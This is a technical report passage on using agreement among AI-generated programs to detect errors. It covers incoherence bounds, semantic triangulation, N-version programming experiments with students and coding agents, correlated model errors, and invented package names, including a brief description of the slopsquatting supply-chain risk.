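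*I* ≤ *E* + *E* = 2*E*, and therefore *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates must average at least 15%. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the right outputs, or assuming that failures are independent across inputs or that wrong programs tend to give different wrong outputs.

The true error rate can be much higher than this bound, especially when the model keeps making the same mistake. The previous section described two hypothetical models that are both wrong 60% of the time. The one with scattered errors disagrees with itself 83% of the time, so its error rate must be at least 42%. The one with a dominant error disagrees with itself 59% of the time, which gives a bound of only 29%.

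Disagreement proves that something is wrong, but its absence doesn't prove that the programs are correct, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose a model always writes a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4. Its programs never disagree, so incoherence is zero and so is the lower bound on the error rate, yet every program gives the wrong answer for 1900.

Valentin and colleagues measured how often disagreement between programs reveals an error. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval and in MBPP, a collection of 426 basic Python exercises. They then ran the programs on about a thousand inputs per task, made by randomly altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Among the tasks where some program gave a wrong output, the programs disagreed in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, so comparing outputs would have missed the errors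 in the rest.

Errors were less likely when the programs agreed. A program's output was wrong 30% of the time across all MBPP tasks, and 19% of the time on tasks where the ten programs never visibly disagreed. On HumanEval the rate fell from 11% to 5%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks, since task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs can be wrong, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a developer who accepted every program without visible disagreement would have reduced the risk of errors but not eliminated it.

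Taking more samples helps at first. With GPT-4o, the share of faulty tasks on which the programs disagreed rose as follows:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Generating fifty programs instead of ten exposed errors on roughly another tenth of the faulty tasks. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 had a smaller effect, raising the detection rate on MBPP from 68% to 74%. The gains level off because some mistakes appear in nearly every program the model writes.

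Raising the temperature setting, which makes the model's output more random, also increased error detection. GPT-4o's programs disagreed on 54% of the faulty MBPP tasks at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 81% at 1.0. The greater variation at the higher setting made mistakes easier to detect, but this doesn't mean the programs were better.

Incoherence was more useful for comparing models than for judging a particular program. The 16 models ranked almost the same by how often their programs disagreed as by how often they were wrong, with correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Across tasks within a single model, the correlation between incoherence and error was lower, averaging 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Shared errors hide many individual mistakes, but they evidently affect different models similarly enough to preserve their ranking.

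### Changing the task to break up shared errors

If a model makes the same mistake whenever it sees a task, a system can try giving it a different task whose answer must fit the answer to the original. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. The new task should need a different algorithm, so that a mistake in one program is unlikely to have an exact match in the other. For instance, if the original task is to turn data into text, the new one might be to recover the data from the text.

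They first measured how concentrated a model's errors are, using thirty programs per task from each of three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on two sets of contest problems. The largest group was wrong in 52% of cases. In 12% of the cases with at least one correct program, a wrong group was larger than every correct one. Together, these figures imply that no program was correct in about 45% of all cases. A plurality vote on these problems therefore fails mostly because there is no correct program to choose, and only abstention can help in those cases. In the remaining failures, a common error outvotes the correct programs.

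In one of their examples, from the CodeElo benchmark, a common error wins the vote. The program receives a target word and a pattern of letters and question marks. It must replace each question mark with a letter so that the target's letters appear in the pattern in order, possibly with other letters between them, or report that this is impossible. For the pattern "a?" and the target "ab", the right answer is "ab".

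GPT-4o's most common mistake is to fill the question marks with the target's letters, starting from the first, even when the pattern already supplies some of them. Given the pattern "a?" and the target "ab", the faulty program fills in an "a", gets "aa", and wrongly reports that the task is impossible. GPT-4o writes programs that behave this way with probability 0.23. According to the first version of the paper by Dai and colleagues, it writes a correct program with a total probability of only 0.14, and one that behaves like the program the system eventually selects with probability 0.07. A plurality vote over many samples therefore returns the faulty program.

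Triangulation uses two further tasks, which the model derives from the original one:

- The listing task asks for every valid way to fill in the pattern. For "a?" and "ab", the only one is "ab".
- The reverse task starts from a filled-in pattern and asks for every target that it would satisfy. For "ab", these are "a", "b" and "ab".

The system samples programs for both tasks and looks for pairs whose outputs are consistent. If the listing program gives "ab" as an answer for the target "ab", the reverse program must include "ab" among the targets that "ab" satisfies. The check also runs in the other direction. The reverse program gives "b" as a target that "ab" satisfies, so the listing program must give "ab" when it receives "a?" and "b".

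After a pair passes, the system uses the listing program to check the programs for the original task. The correct program returns "ab", which is on the list. The faulty one reports that there is no answer, so the system discards it despite its greater support.

The agreement formula from the previous section explains why this can work. In the CodeElo example, two matching programs for the original task would share the common error 2.7 times as often as the correct behaviour (0.23² = 0.0529, compared with 0.14² = 0.0196), even if all the correct programs behaved alike. When the programs come from different tasks, each square becomes a product of two probabilities, as it does with two different models. Suppose the model also solves the new task with probability 0.14, but makes the corresponding error with probability only 0.02. A matching pair would then be correct about four times as often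 as it shared the error (0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196, compared with 0.23 × 0.02 = 0.0046).

This advantage depends on a strict check. Each behaviour in one task must correspond to exactly one behaviour in the other, or a vague answer could match many different errors. Dai and colleagues proved that their checks meet this requirement, using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When they removed part of each check, the probability that a matching program was correct fell by 23% on average. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about how models make mistakes, a suitable change of task beats a plurality vote on average. The proof shows that such a change exists but doesn't identify it for a given task, so experiments are needed to test whether reversing a task is enough.

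In their experiments, superficial changes to the task, such as translating the description into Chinese or shifting a number by one, hardly made agreement more reliable. Reversing the task helped much more. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, a program that passed the reversal checks was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the strongest alternative check.

The gain was smaller when the system had to choose a program or abstain. The proportion of returned programs that were correct was 7.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.6) with triangulation than with a majority rule, which required at least half of the samples to behave alike. With GPT-4o, triangulation found correct programs for five problems on which the majority rule had abstained. In a repeated test on 50 problems, justified abstentions also counted as successes. Triangulation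 had the higher success rate with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it succeeded on 69.6% of problems and the majority rule on 73.1%.

Triangulation also used 4.9 times as many tokens as a plurality vote and took 2.5 times as long. Dai and colleagues argue that a vote could not match triangulation by drawing more samples, because they would only reinforce the dominant error. That is true of tasks like the CodeElo example. On tasks where the correct programs form the largest group but not a majority, a vote might do as well with less computation.

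In about two thirds of triangulation's failures, the system rejected a correct program, usually because the model could not solve the altered task. The user then gets no program but is not misled. In the remaining third, the system returned a wrong program. Half of those cases came from the same error appearing in the solutions to both tasks, often because the model had solved the reverse task by calling its own solution to the original one. Most of the others came from test inputs that did not reveal a difference.

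The inputs came from the same model as the programs. Dai and colleagues found that a larger share of these inputs distinguished between programs on tasks that the model rarely solved. This is some reassurance that the inputs were not weakest on the tasks the model found hardest, although programs for hard tasks also tend to vary more, which makes them easier to tell apart.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

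All these methods except triangulation assume that correct programs agree, but on many tasks correct programs can give different outputs. If a user asks for a positive number from the list 1, −1, 3, one program can return 1 and another 3, and both are correct. Dai and colleagues call such a task inexact, because its description leaves open a detail that doesn't matter. They distinguish it from an ambiguous task, whose description allows a reading the user did not intend. For example, "three distinct elements" of a list could mean three different values or three different positions.

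The bound on error fails for inexact tasks. Suppose a task asks for any positive number in a list, and half of a model's programs return the first one while half return the last. If those numbers differ, two programs chosen at random disagree half the time, so the bound implies that at least a quarter of the outputs are wrong, even though all of them are right. Valentin and colleagues' result that disagreement always indicates an error holds only for tasks with a single correct output.

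Voting can also fail when most programs are correct, because correct programs can behave differently. If 60% of programs are correct but split equally among three valid behaviours, each behaviour has 20% support. A wrong behaviour shared by 25% of programs would then win a plurality vote, and a system that requires a majority would abstain.

Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of programming contest problems have no unique correct output, and suspect that the proportion is higher among ordinary requests. A user who asks for a script to extract all customers from a spreadsheet may not care whether the script sorts them, or whether it prints them or saves them to a file. An exact comparison of outputs would put programs that differ in these ways into separate groups, so it suits contest problems better than much everyday programming.

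Triangulation can handle an inexact task because the listing program gives every valid output, and a candidate passes if its answer appears anywhere on the list. Dai and colleagues tested this on 31 CodeElo problems with several valid answers. The proportion of returned programs that were correct was about 30 percentage points higher with triangulation than with a plurality vote. It was about 10 points higher than with the majority rule, but with so few problems this difference was not statistically significant. The majority rule remained competitive when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, but when DeepSeek-V3 wrote them, only 12.5% of the programs the rule returned were correct.

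The approach has limits. Some tasks have too many valid answers to list, and others are hard to reverse, such as those with only a yes or no answer, where a vast number of inputs may lead to the same output. Dai and colleagues also treat a program as a function that turns an input into an output, which fits a contest problem but not an application that stores data and responds to its users over time.

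### Whether several samples are several agents

Under this report's definition, each sample can count as an agent, because a language model has received the task and completed it alone. Five copies of one model that work separately with identical instructions are the same as five samples. Calling copies of a model a team is useful only if they have different instructions, tools or information, or can respond to one another.

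Five programs from one model share the same most common error, so they should not be treated as the work of five independent experts. Agreement among them measures how consistently the model responds to a task. The experiments with GPT-4.1 show that this information is useful, but even a hundred samples would only measure the model's tendencies more precisely, not correct them.

The results with translated descriptions suggest that different wording does little to change those habits. A task that needs a different algorithm changes them more. Another option is to use a different model. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report that their remaining hard mistakes generally arose when one model settled on a single flawed interpretation, and that a mixture of models tended to disagree in such cases, so the system abstained.

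## Experiments that vote among programs from different models

If copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, a vote among programs by different authors might work better. N-version programming relies on this idea. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. This check protects an aircraft only if the two programs rarely make the same mistake.

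### Twenty-seven programs by human programmers

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same Pascal program without discussing it. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, received up to 100 points from a radar and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It used the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor, and returned 241 yes-or-no values in all.

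Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with multiple failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

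Programs from the two universities often failed on the same inputs, so the students' shared teaching cannot fully explain these failures. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

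However, a shared misconception does not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. A vote could have corrected most of these failures.

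Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, an idea that Eckhardt and Lee had modeled mathematically. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary tests catch most of the mistakes that only one programmer makes, leaving those that several programmers make. If so, programs that have passed some tests will have more correlated failures than untested ones, and voting will help least with the errors that remain.

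Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment. The original conclusion was only that a system that votes among several programs may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, though it can still be more reliable than a single program.

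### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents instead of students. They used the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. The researchers paired five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with a range of models to make 23 agents, and asked each agent for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

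Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong output. The table compares the programs that passed with those from 1986.

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
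| Expected number if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than those of the 1986 students, though Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates. The agents' failures coincided about four times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students. This comparison is misleading because one very unreliable program raises the number of coincident failures expected for the agents, which makes them look more independent than the students.

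Most of the shared failures came from two similar conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program needs to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

A circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), with the first two on its edge. Their circumcircle has centre (4, −3) and radius 5. If the condition is whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 4.5, the right answer is yes, but a program that uses the circumcircle returns no.

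The two circles differ only when the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, and then the mistake matters only if the given radius lies between their radii. The mistake is therefore easy to miss in testing. Most of the programs with it seem to have failed on 419 of the million inputs, and a program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation suits a smaller group of failures, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle and the two possible methods give different results in very close cases. It suits the circumcircle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer and the agents used the wrong formula. A clearer specification might not have prevented this unless its writer had foreseen the mistake.

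Programs from different agent systems or in different programming languages were only somewhat less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system, such as Claude Code, failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages.

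### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They describe this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

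The average combines two very different effects. Ron and colleagues give summary figures and don't list each program's failures, but the following counts, inferred from those figures, match them closely.

| Number of programs | Failures of each |
|---:|---:|
| 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 419 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 1 | 969 |
| 1 | 10,469 |

The program with 10,469 failures accounts for 56% of all failures, and so for 56% of the single-program average. The correlations between programs indicate that this program and the one with 969 failures also failed on the 419 inputs that the group of sixteen failed on, which brings the number of programs that failed on those inputs to 18.

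A vote among three programs fails on those inputs if at least two of them belong to the 18. The number of such groups is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

The two programs with ten failures seem to have failed on the same ten inputs, which affects another 46 groups. The average number of failures per group should then be

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is exactly the published figure. The inference also gives the published number of groups without a failure, 11,844, and the published number of pairs with identical failures, 121. It is still an inference, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for wrong counts to match all of these.

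These counts make it possible to separate the failures on the 419 inputs from all the others.

| Average number of failures | One program | Vote among three |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the 419 inputs where 18 programs failed | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| On all other inputs | 230.3 | 0.03 |

Voting removed almost every failure outside the 419 inputs, but only a sixth of the failures on those inputs. This supports the claim that agreement filters out scattered errors, and shows that a single shared mistake can survive. If Ron and colleagues had left out the worst program, the average would have fallen only from 173 to 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

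If programs failed independently, leaving out that program would also lower the expected number of inputs on which at least two fail from 115 to about 31. The observed number stays at 429, about 14 times the expected number.

The students' programs gained much more from voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that a vote among three of them failed 19 times less often than a single program on average. Without the worst program, it still failed 11 times less often. The corresponding factors for the agents' programs are 3 and 1.4. The students made more varied mistakes, so two programs in a group of three were less likely to fail together.

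Both experiments used one specification, and the gain from voting can vary widely even when the programs stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues also analysed an experiment that ran 20 programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of 2 under one condition and 64 under another.

A larger group would have helped the agents, because only 18 of the 48 programs had the circumcircle mistake. Based on the inferred counts, the vote fails on the 419 inputs in 31% of groups of three and 27% of groups of five, while a vote among all 48 programs does not fail on any of them.

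A user could have done just as well with any one of the 11 programs written with Codex that passed the acceptance tests, because none of them ever failed. Nobody could have known this in advance, but a vote that has to include weaker agents is at a disadvantage against the best agent alone.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more problems. Twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and formed groups from the rest.

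In this analysis, a group solves a problem if, on every test, more than half of its programs pass. On average, a single program was right with probability 0.88, a vote among three with 0.90, and a vote among five with 0.91. But only 68% of the retained programs passed every test, including those for extreme inputs, so the 0.88 may cover only ordinary inputs or give some problems more weight.

A gain of three percentage points is hard to interpret alone, because programs that are nearly always right leave little to improve. Nogueira and colleagues therefore compare the gain with what independent failures would have allowed. They call the result redundancy effectiveness:

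(*V* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*),

where *A* is the average reliability of the individual programs, *V* is the reliability of their vote, and *R* is what the vote's reliability would be if the same programs failed independently. A value of 1 means that voting achieved all of the gain expected under independence, and 0 means that it achieved none.

Suppose that three programs each fail one of ten tests. None is fully right, so *A* is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability

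0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. Among 100 such groups, the vote should therefore be right in about 75. If it is right in only 33, because two programs fail the same test in the other 67, redundancy effectiveness is 33/75 = 0.44.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the same value for groups of five. It implies that independent failures would have raised reliability from 0.88 to about 0.95, removing more than half of the wrong results, whereas the actual vote removed about a quarter. Effectiveness was already 0.43 with three programs, so adding more did not bring the groups closer to what independence would allow.

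These figures probably understate what a plurality vote could do. Nogueira and colleagues count the vote as wrong whenever three of five programs fail a test, even if the two correct outputs are the only ones that match and so would win a plurality. This matters most when programs run out of time, a common failure in the study, because those programs return no output that could match another.

The choice of problems also affects the result. The researchers started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy, 255 because the reference solutions were short, and six because they had several valid outputs. A vote can add little on easy problems, where most programs are already right, or on very hard ones, where there may be no right program to choose. The average gain on all 1,651 problems could therefore be smaller than three percentage points.

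The three basic tests would also have removed most programs that rely on an invented function or package, because such programs usually crash. The acceptance tests of Ron and colleagues had the same effect. Both studies therefore mainly measure shared errors in programs that run, and provide little evidence about whether models invent the same names.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

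Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of programs that shared a characteristic with groups that varied in it. The table gives redundancy effectiveness for groups of five.

| What varied | Same for all five programs | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the largest difference. Mixing programming languages helped somewhat, perhaps because they offer different built-in tools. Mixing prompts hardly helped. The prompts asked for a program directly, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional solution, and even the last did little to change which tests the programs failed. Dai and colleagues likewise found that superficial changes to a task did not make agreement much more reliable.

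How similar two programs looked was a poor guide to whether they failed the same tests. In C++, two programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. But programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

To measure this, Nogueira and colleagues count the tests that two programs both fail. If the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. Two programs that each fail two of ten tests should therefore share 0.4 failures. If they fail the same two tests, the difference is 1.6, or three standard deviations. Over all pairs, the difference averaged 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows.

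Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases than on ordinary tests. But their measure also increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. That difference alone would raise a score of 2.04 to about 3.0, so the true increase in correlation may be small.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most had the same underlying fault of looking only at overall quantities, such as the size of the grid. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as an illusion of diversity. The different patterns are still useful for a vote, which can correct failures that occur on different inputs even if they have the same cause. The shared fault matters more when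 a new input triggers it in all the programs that have it.

On another problem, the programs ran out of time on the same large inputs because they used a loop where a short calculation would do. These mistakes were also concentrated in certain models, with four models writing 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time. The strongest models did not make this mistake.

Even so, no mixture beat GPT-OSS, the best of the twelve models, which was right with probability 0.98. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and the highest redundancy effectiveness, 0.69 in groups of five. High effectiveness means that voting made good use of the differences between the programs, but the result can still be less reliable than the stronger model alone.

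### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models had more distinctive failures, which suggests that voting might work better as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, with more options for most questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

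Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

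Kim and colleagues measure whether two wrong answers are the same, while Nogueira and colleagues measure whether two programs fail the same test, even if their outputs differ. Strong models may avoid the simple mistakes that weak models share, such as using a slow algorithm, and still choose the same tempting wrong answer to a difficult question. Kim and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a plurality vote, but multiple-choice questions have far fewer possible wrong answers than a programming task.

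The experiment with coding agents used stronger models than Nogueira and colleagues did, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but some agents still made the same circumcircle mistake. One specification cannot establish a trend, but the result shows that capable agents from different companies can make the same mistake in code.

### The popularity trap

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) appears to give the strongest evidence against consensus. It reports that choosing the programs most similar to the others leads to a "popularity trap", in which common but wrong solutions are chosen over correct ones.

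Ten fairly small models from five families each wrote ten programs for every task, for a total of 100 candidates per task. The models had to repair faulty Java code in HumanEval-Java and Defects4J, and write new programs in LiveCodeBench. A selection rule kept ten of the 100 candidates, and a task counted as solved if at least one of the ten passed the tests. The table shows the number of tasks solved. The rules based on similarity used CodeBLEU, which compares the text and structure of two programs without running them.

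| | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 164 | 525 | 454 |
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| The ten candidates most similar to the rest | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| The ten least similar | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| Ten chosen to differ from one another | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| The first candidate from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| At least one of all 100 correct | 141 | 205 | 185 |

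Choosing the most similar candidates did badly everywhere. On Defects4J it solved 25 tasks, although the pool contained a correct repair for 205. Choosing ten candidates that differed from one another solved 164. Mixing models added correct candidates, since the best single model solved 112.

These results do not show that an ordinary vote would fail, because Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured how similarly the programs were written, while an ordinary vote runs them and compares their outputs. Suppose 20 correct programs use several different methods, and 12 wrong ones are nearly identical copies. The wrong programs can have the highest similarity scores, but the correct ones form the largest group when programs are grouped by output.

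Near-copies were especially likely here because the ten programs from each model came from beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes and often produces nearly identical texts. A rule that favours similarity can then choose ten versions of one model's answer. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues observe that a model's outputs often failed in the same way.

The study's measure of success also favours variety, because ten nearly identical candidates amount to a single attempt. The user must then find the correct candidate, which in the experiment meant running the benchmark's tests, whereas a vote returns one program without needing them. The study therefore shows that a user who has good tests should try a varied set of programs, and that textual similarity is a poor basis for choosing them. It does not measure how often the most common behaviour is wrong.

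### When a mixture beats its best model

Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, also used similarity between programs, but took only one program from each of 14 models. Their system, EnsLLM, compares the structure of each pair of programs with CodeBLEU and uses a tool called CrossHair to search for inputs on which the two give different outputs. It adds up each program's similarity to all the others and returns the one with the highest total.

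| Percentage of problems solved | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, the best single model | 83.5 | 43.4 |
| EnsLLM, structure only | 85.9 | 49.5 |
| EnsLLM, behaviour only | 89.6 | 47.9 |
| EnsLLM, both | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| At least one of the 14 programs correct | 90.9 | 53.8 |

Even structural similarity alone beat GPT-4o here. This fits the explanation that near-copies from the same model helped cause the popularity trap, since a model that contributes only one program cannot support it with near-copies. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison does not prove this explanation.

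Mahmud and colleagues assume that models do not make identical mistakes, and support this with their HumanEval results. They report that 121 of the 164 problems were solved by at least two models, and another 28 by exactly one. EnsLLM chose a correct program for all 121 and for 27 of the 28. On the problem it missed, three models had made similar mistakes.

This breakdown is inconsistent with the paper's other results. GPT-4o's score means it solved 137 problems, so it must have been the only model to solve at least 16 of them. By the same calculation, GPT-4 must have been the only model to solve at least 14. That makes at least 30 such problems, but the breakdown has only 28. It would also be surprising if a method based on similarity found the one correct program among 14 nearly every time. The overall scores may still be right, but the breakdown is weak evidence that models avoid identical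 mistakes.

If the scores are right, a mixture of models can beat its best member by about seven percentage points. Nogueira and colleagues found no such gain, and in Liu's experiment on HumanEval+, a vote among four models did slightly worse than the best one. The gain may depend on how far the best model leads the others and how much room it leaves for improvement. GPT-4o led GPT-4 by only about one percentage point on both EnsLLM benchmarks, whereas GPT-OSS was already right 98% of the time and its partners mostly added errors.

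Weaker models did not harm EnsLLM, however. It solved 87.2% of the HumanEval problems with only the five best models, three percentage points less than with all 14. Mahmud and colleagues did not test 14 programs from GPT-4o alone, so some of EnsLLM's gain over a single GPT-4o attempt may come from having more programs to choose from, regardless of which models wrote them.

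## Measurements of package names that several models invent

Nogueira et al. and Ron et al. discarded programs that failed basic tests, so their results provide little evidence about code that relies on something invented. Package names provide more direct evidence. Researchers can check thousands of names by looking them up in the registry, without writing tests or deciding what a user meant. They can also easily see when two models have invented the same name.

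Invented names are also a security risk. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who asks a model for Python code to store a password safely. The model's code imports a nonexistent package, `securehashlib`. An attacker who notices that models suggest this name can register it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and upload a package that hashes passwords but also secretly sends them to the attacker. Anyone who then installs the package to run the model's code installs the attacker's version. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

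Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, the package `opencv-python` is imported with `import cv2`. Several models will write this line because it is correct, so a study that counts `cv2` as an invented name will overstate how often models invent the same names.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models suggested did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, of which 81% were each invented by only one model, even though the 16 included several versions of the same models.

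Repeated attempts by one model varied much less than attempts by different models. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and did not come back at all for 39%. A vote among copies of one model would therefore accept many invented names, while a second model would usually not have invented the same name.

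However, the 81% figure overstates how safe a vote among different models is. It counts each name once, whether the name appeared once or hundreds of times, and users are more likely to encounter the common names.

### Five models in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the suggested names against the live registries, using two methods per registry, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. Churilov did not count a name as invented if the models had only imported it and it belonged to a known real package.

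Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions were invented. To measure overlap, Churilov divided the number of names that both models in a pair invented by the number that at least one of them invented. The average across pairs was 0.219. At that value, if two models invent equally many names, each shares about 36% of its invented names with the other.

All five models invented the same 104 names. The table compares these with the other invented names. The total number of mentions is the sum of the models' published counts.

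| | Distinct names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| Invented by one to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

The 104 names make up under 5% of the invented names but about 42% of the mentions. Most invented names are rare and differ between models, as the claim about hallucinations predicts, but models often share the common ones.

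Churilov counted names across about 40,000 prompts, whereas a vote compares answers to one prompt, so the 42% figure doesn't show how many invented packages a vote would accept. Two models may have used the same invented name for different tasks, in which case a vote would reject it both times.

The counts put an upper limit on how often a unanimous vote could have accepted an invented name. Each prompt on which all five models invented the same name accounts for at least five of the 2,699 mentions, so there were at most 539 such prompts, or 1.3% of the total. A single model invented at least one name on 2.2% to 3.4% of prompts. Requiring all five models to suggest a package would therefore have reduced the number of prompts with an invented name, perhaps by a lot. The counts give no useful limit for a vote that requires only three of the five models to agree.

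Such a vote would also reject many real packages. One program might download a web page with `requests` and another with `httpx`, and both would be correct. When a task has several right answers, disagreement does not show that either model is wrong.

There is some evidence that models fail on the same prompts. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke invented package names. If the model's code still contained a suspicious package after two attempts, the larger Llama 3.3 70B took over, and it produced clean code in only 14 of 85 cases. However, the two models belong to the same family, and their failures may have involved different package names.

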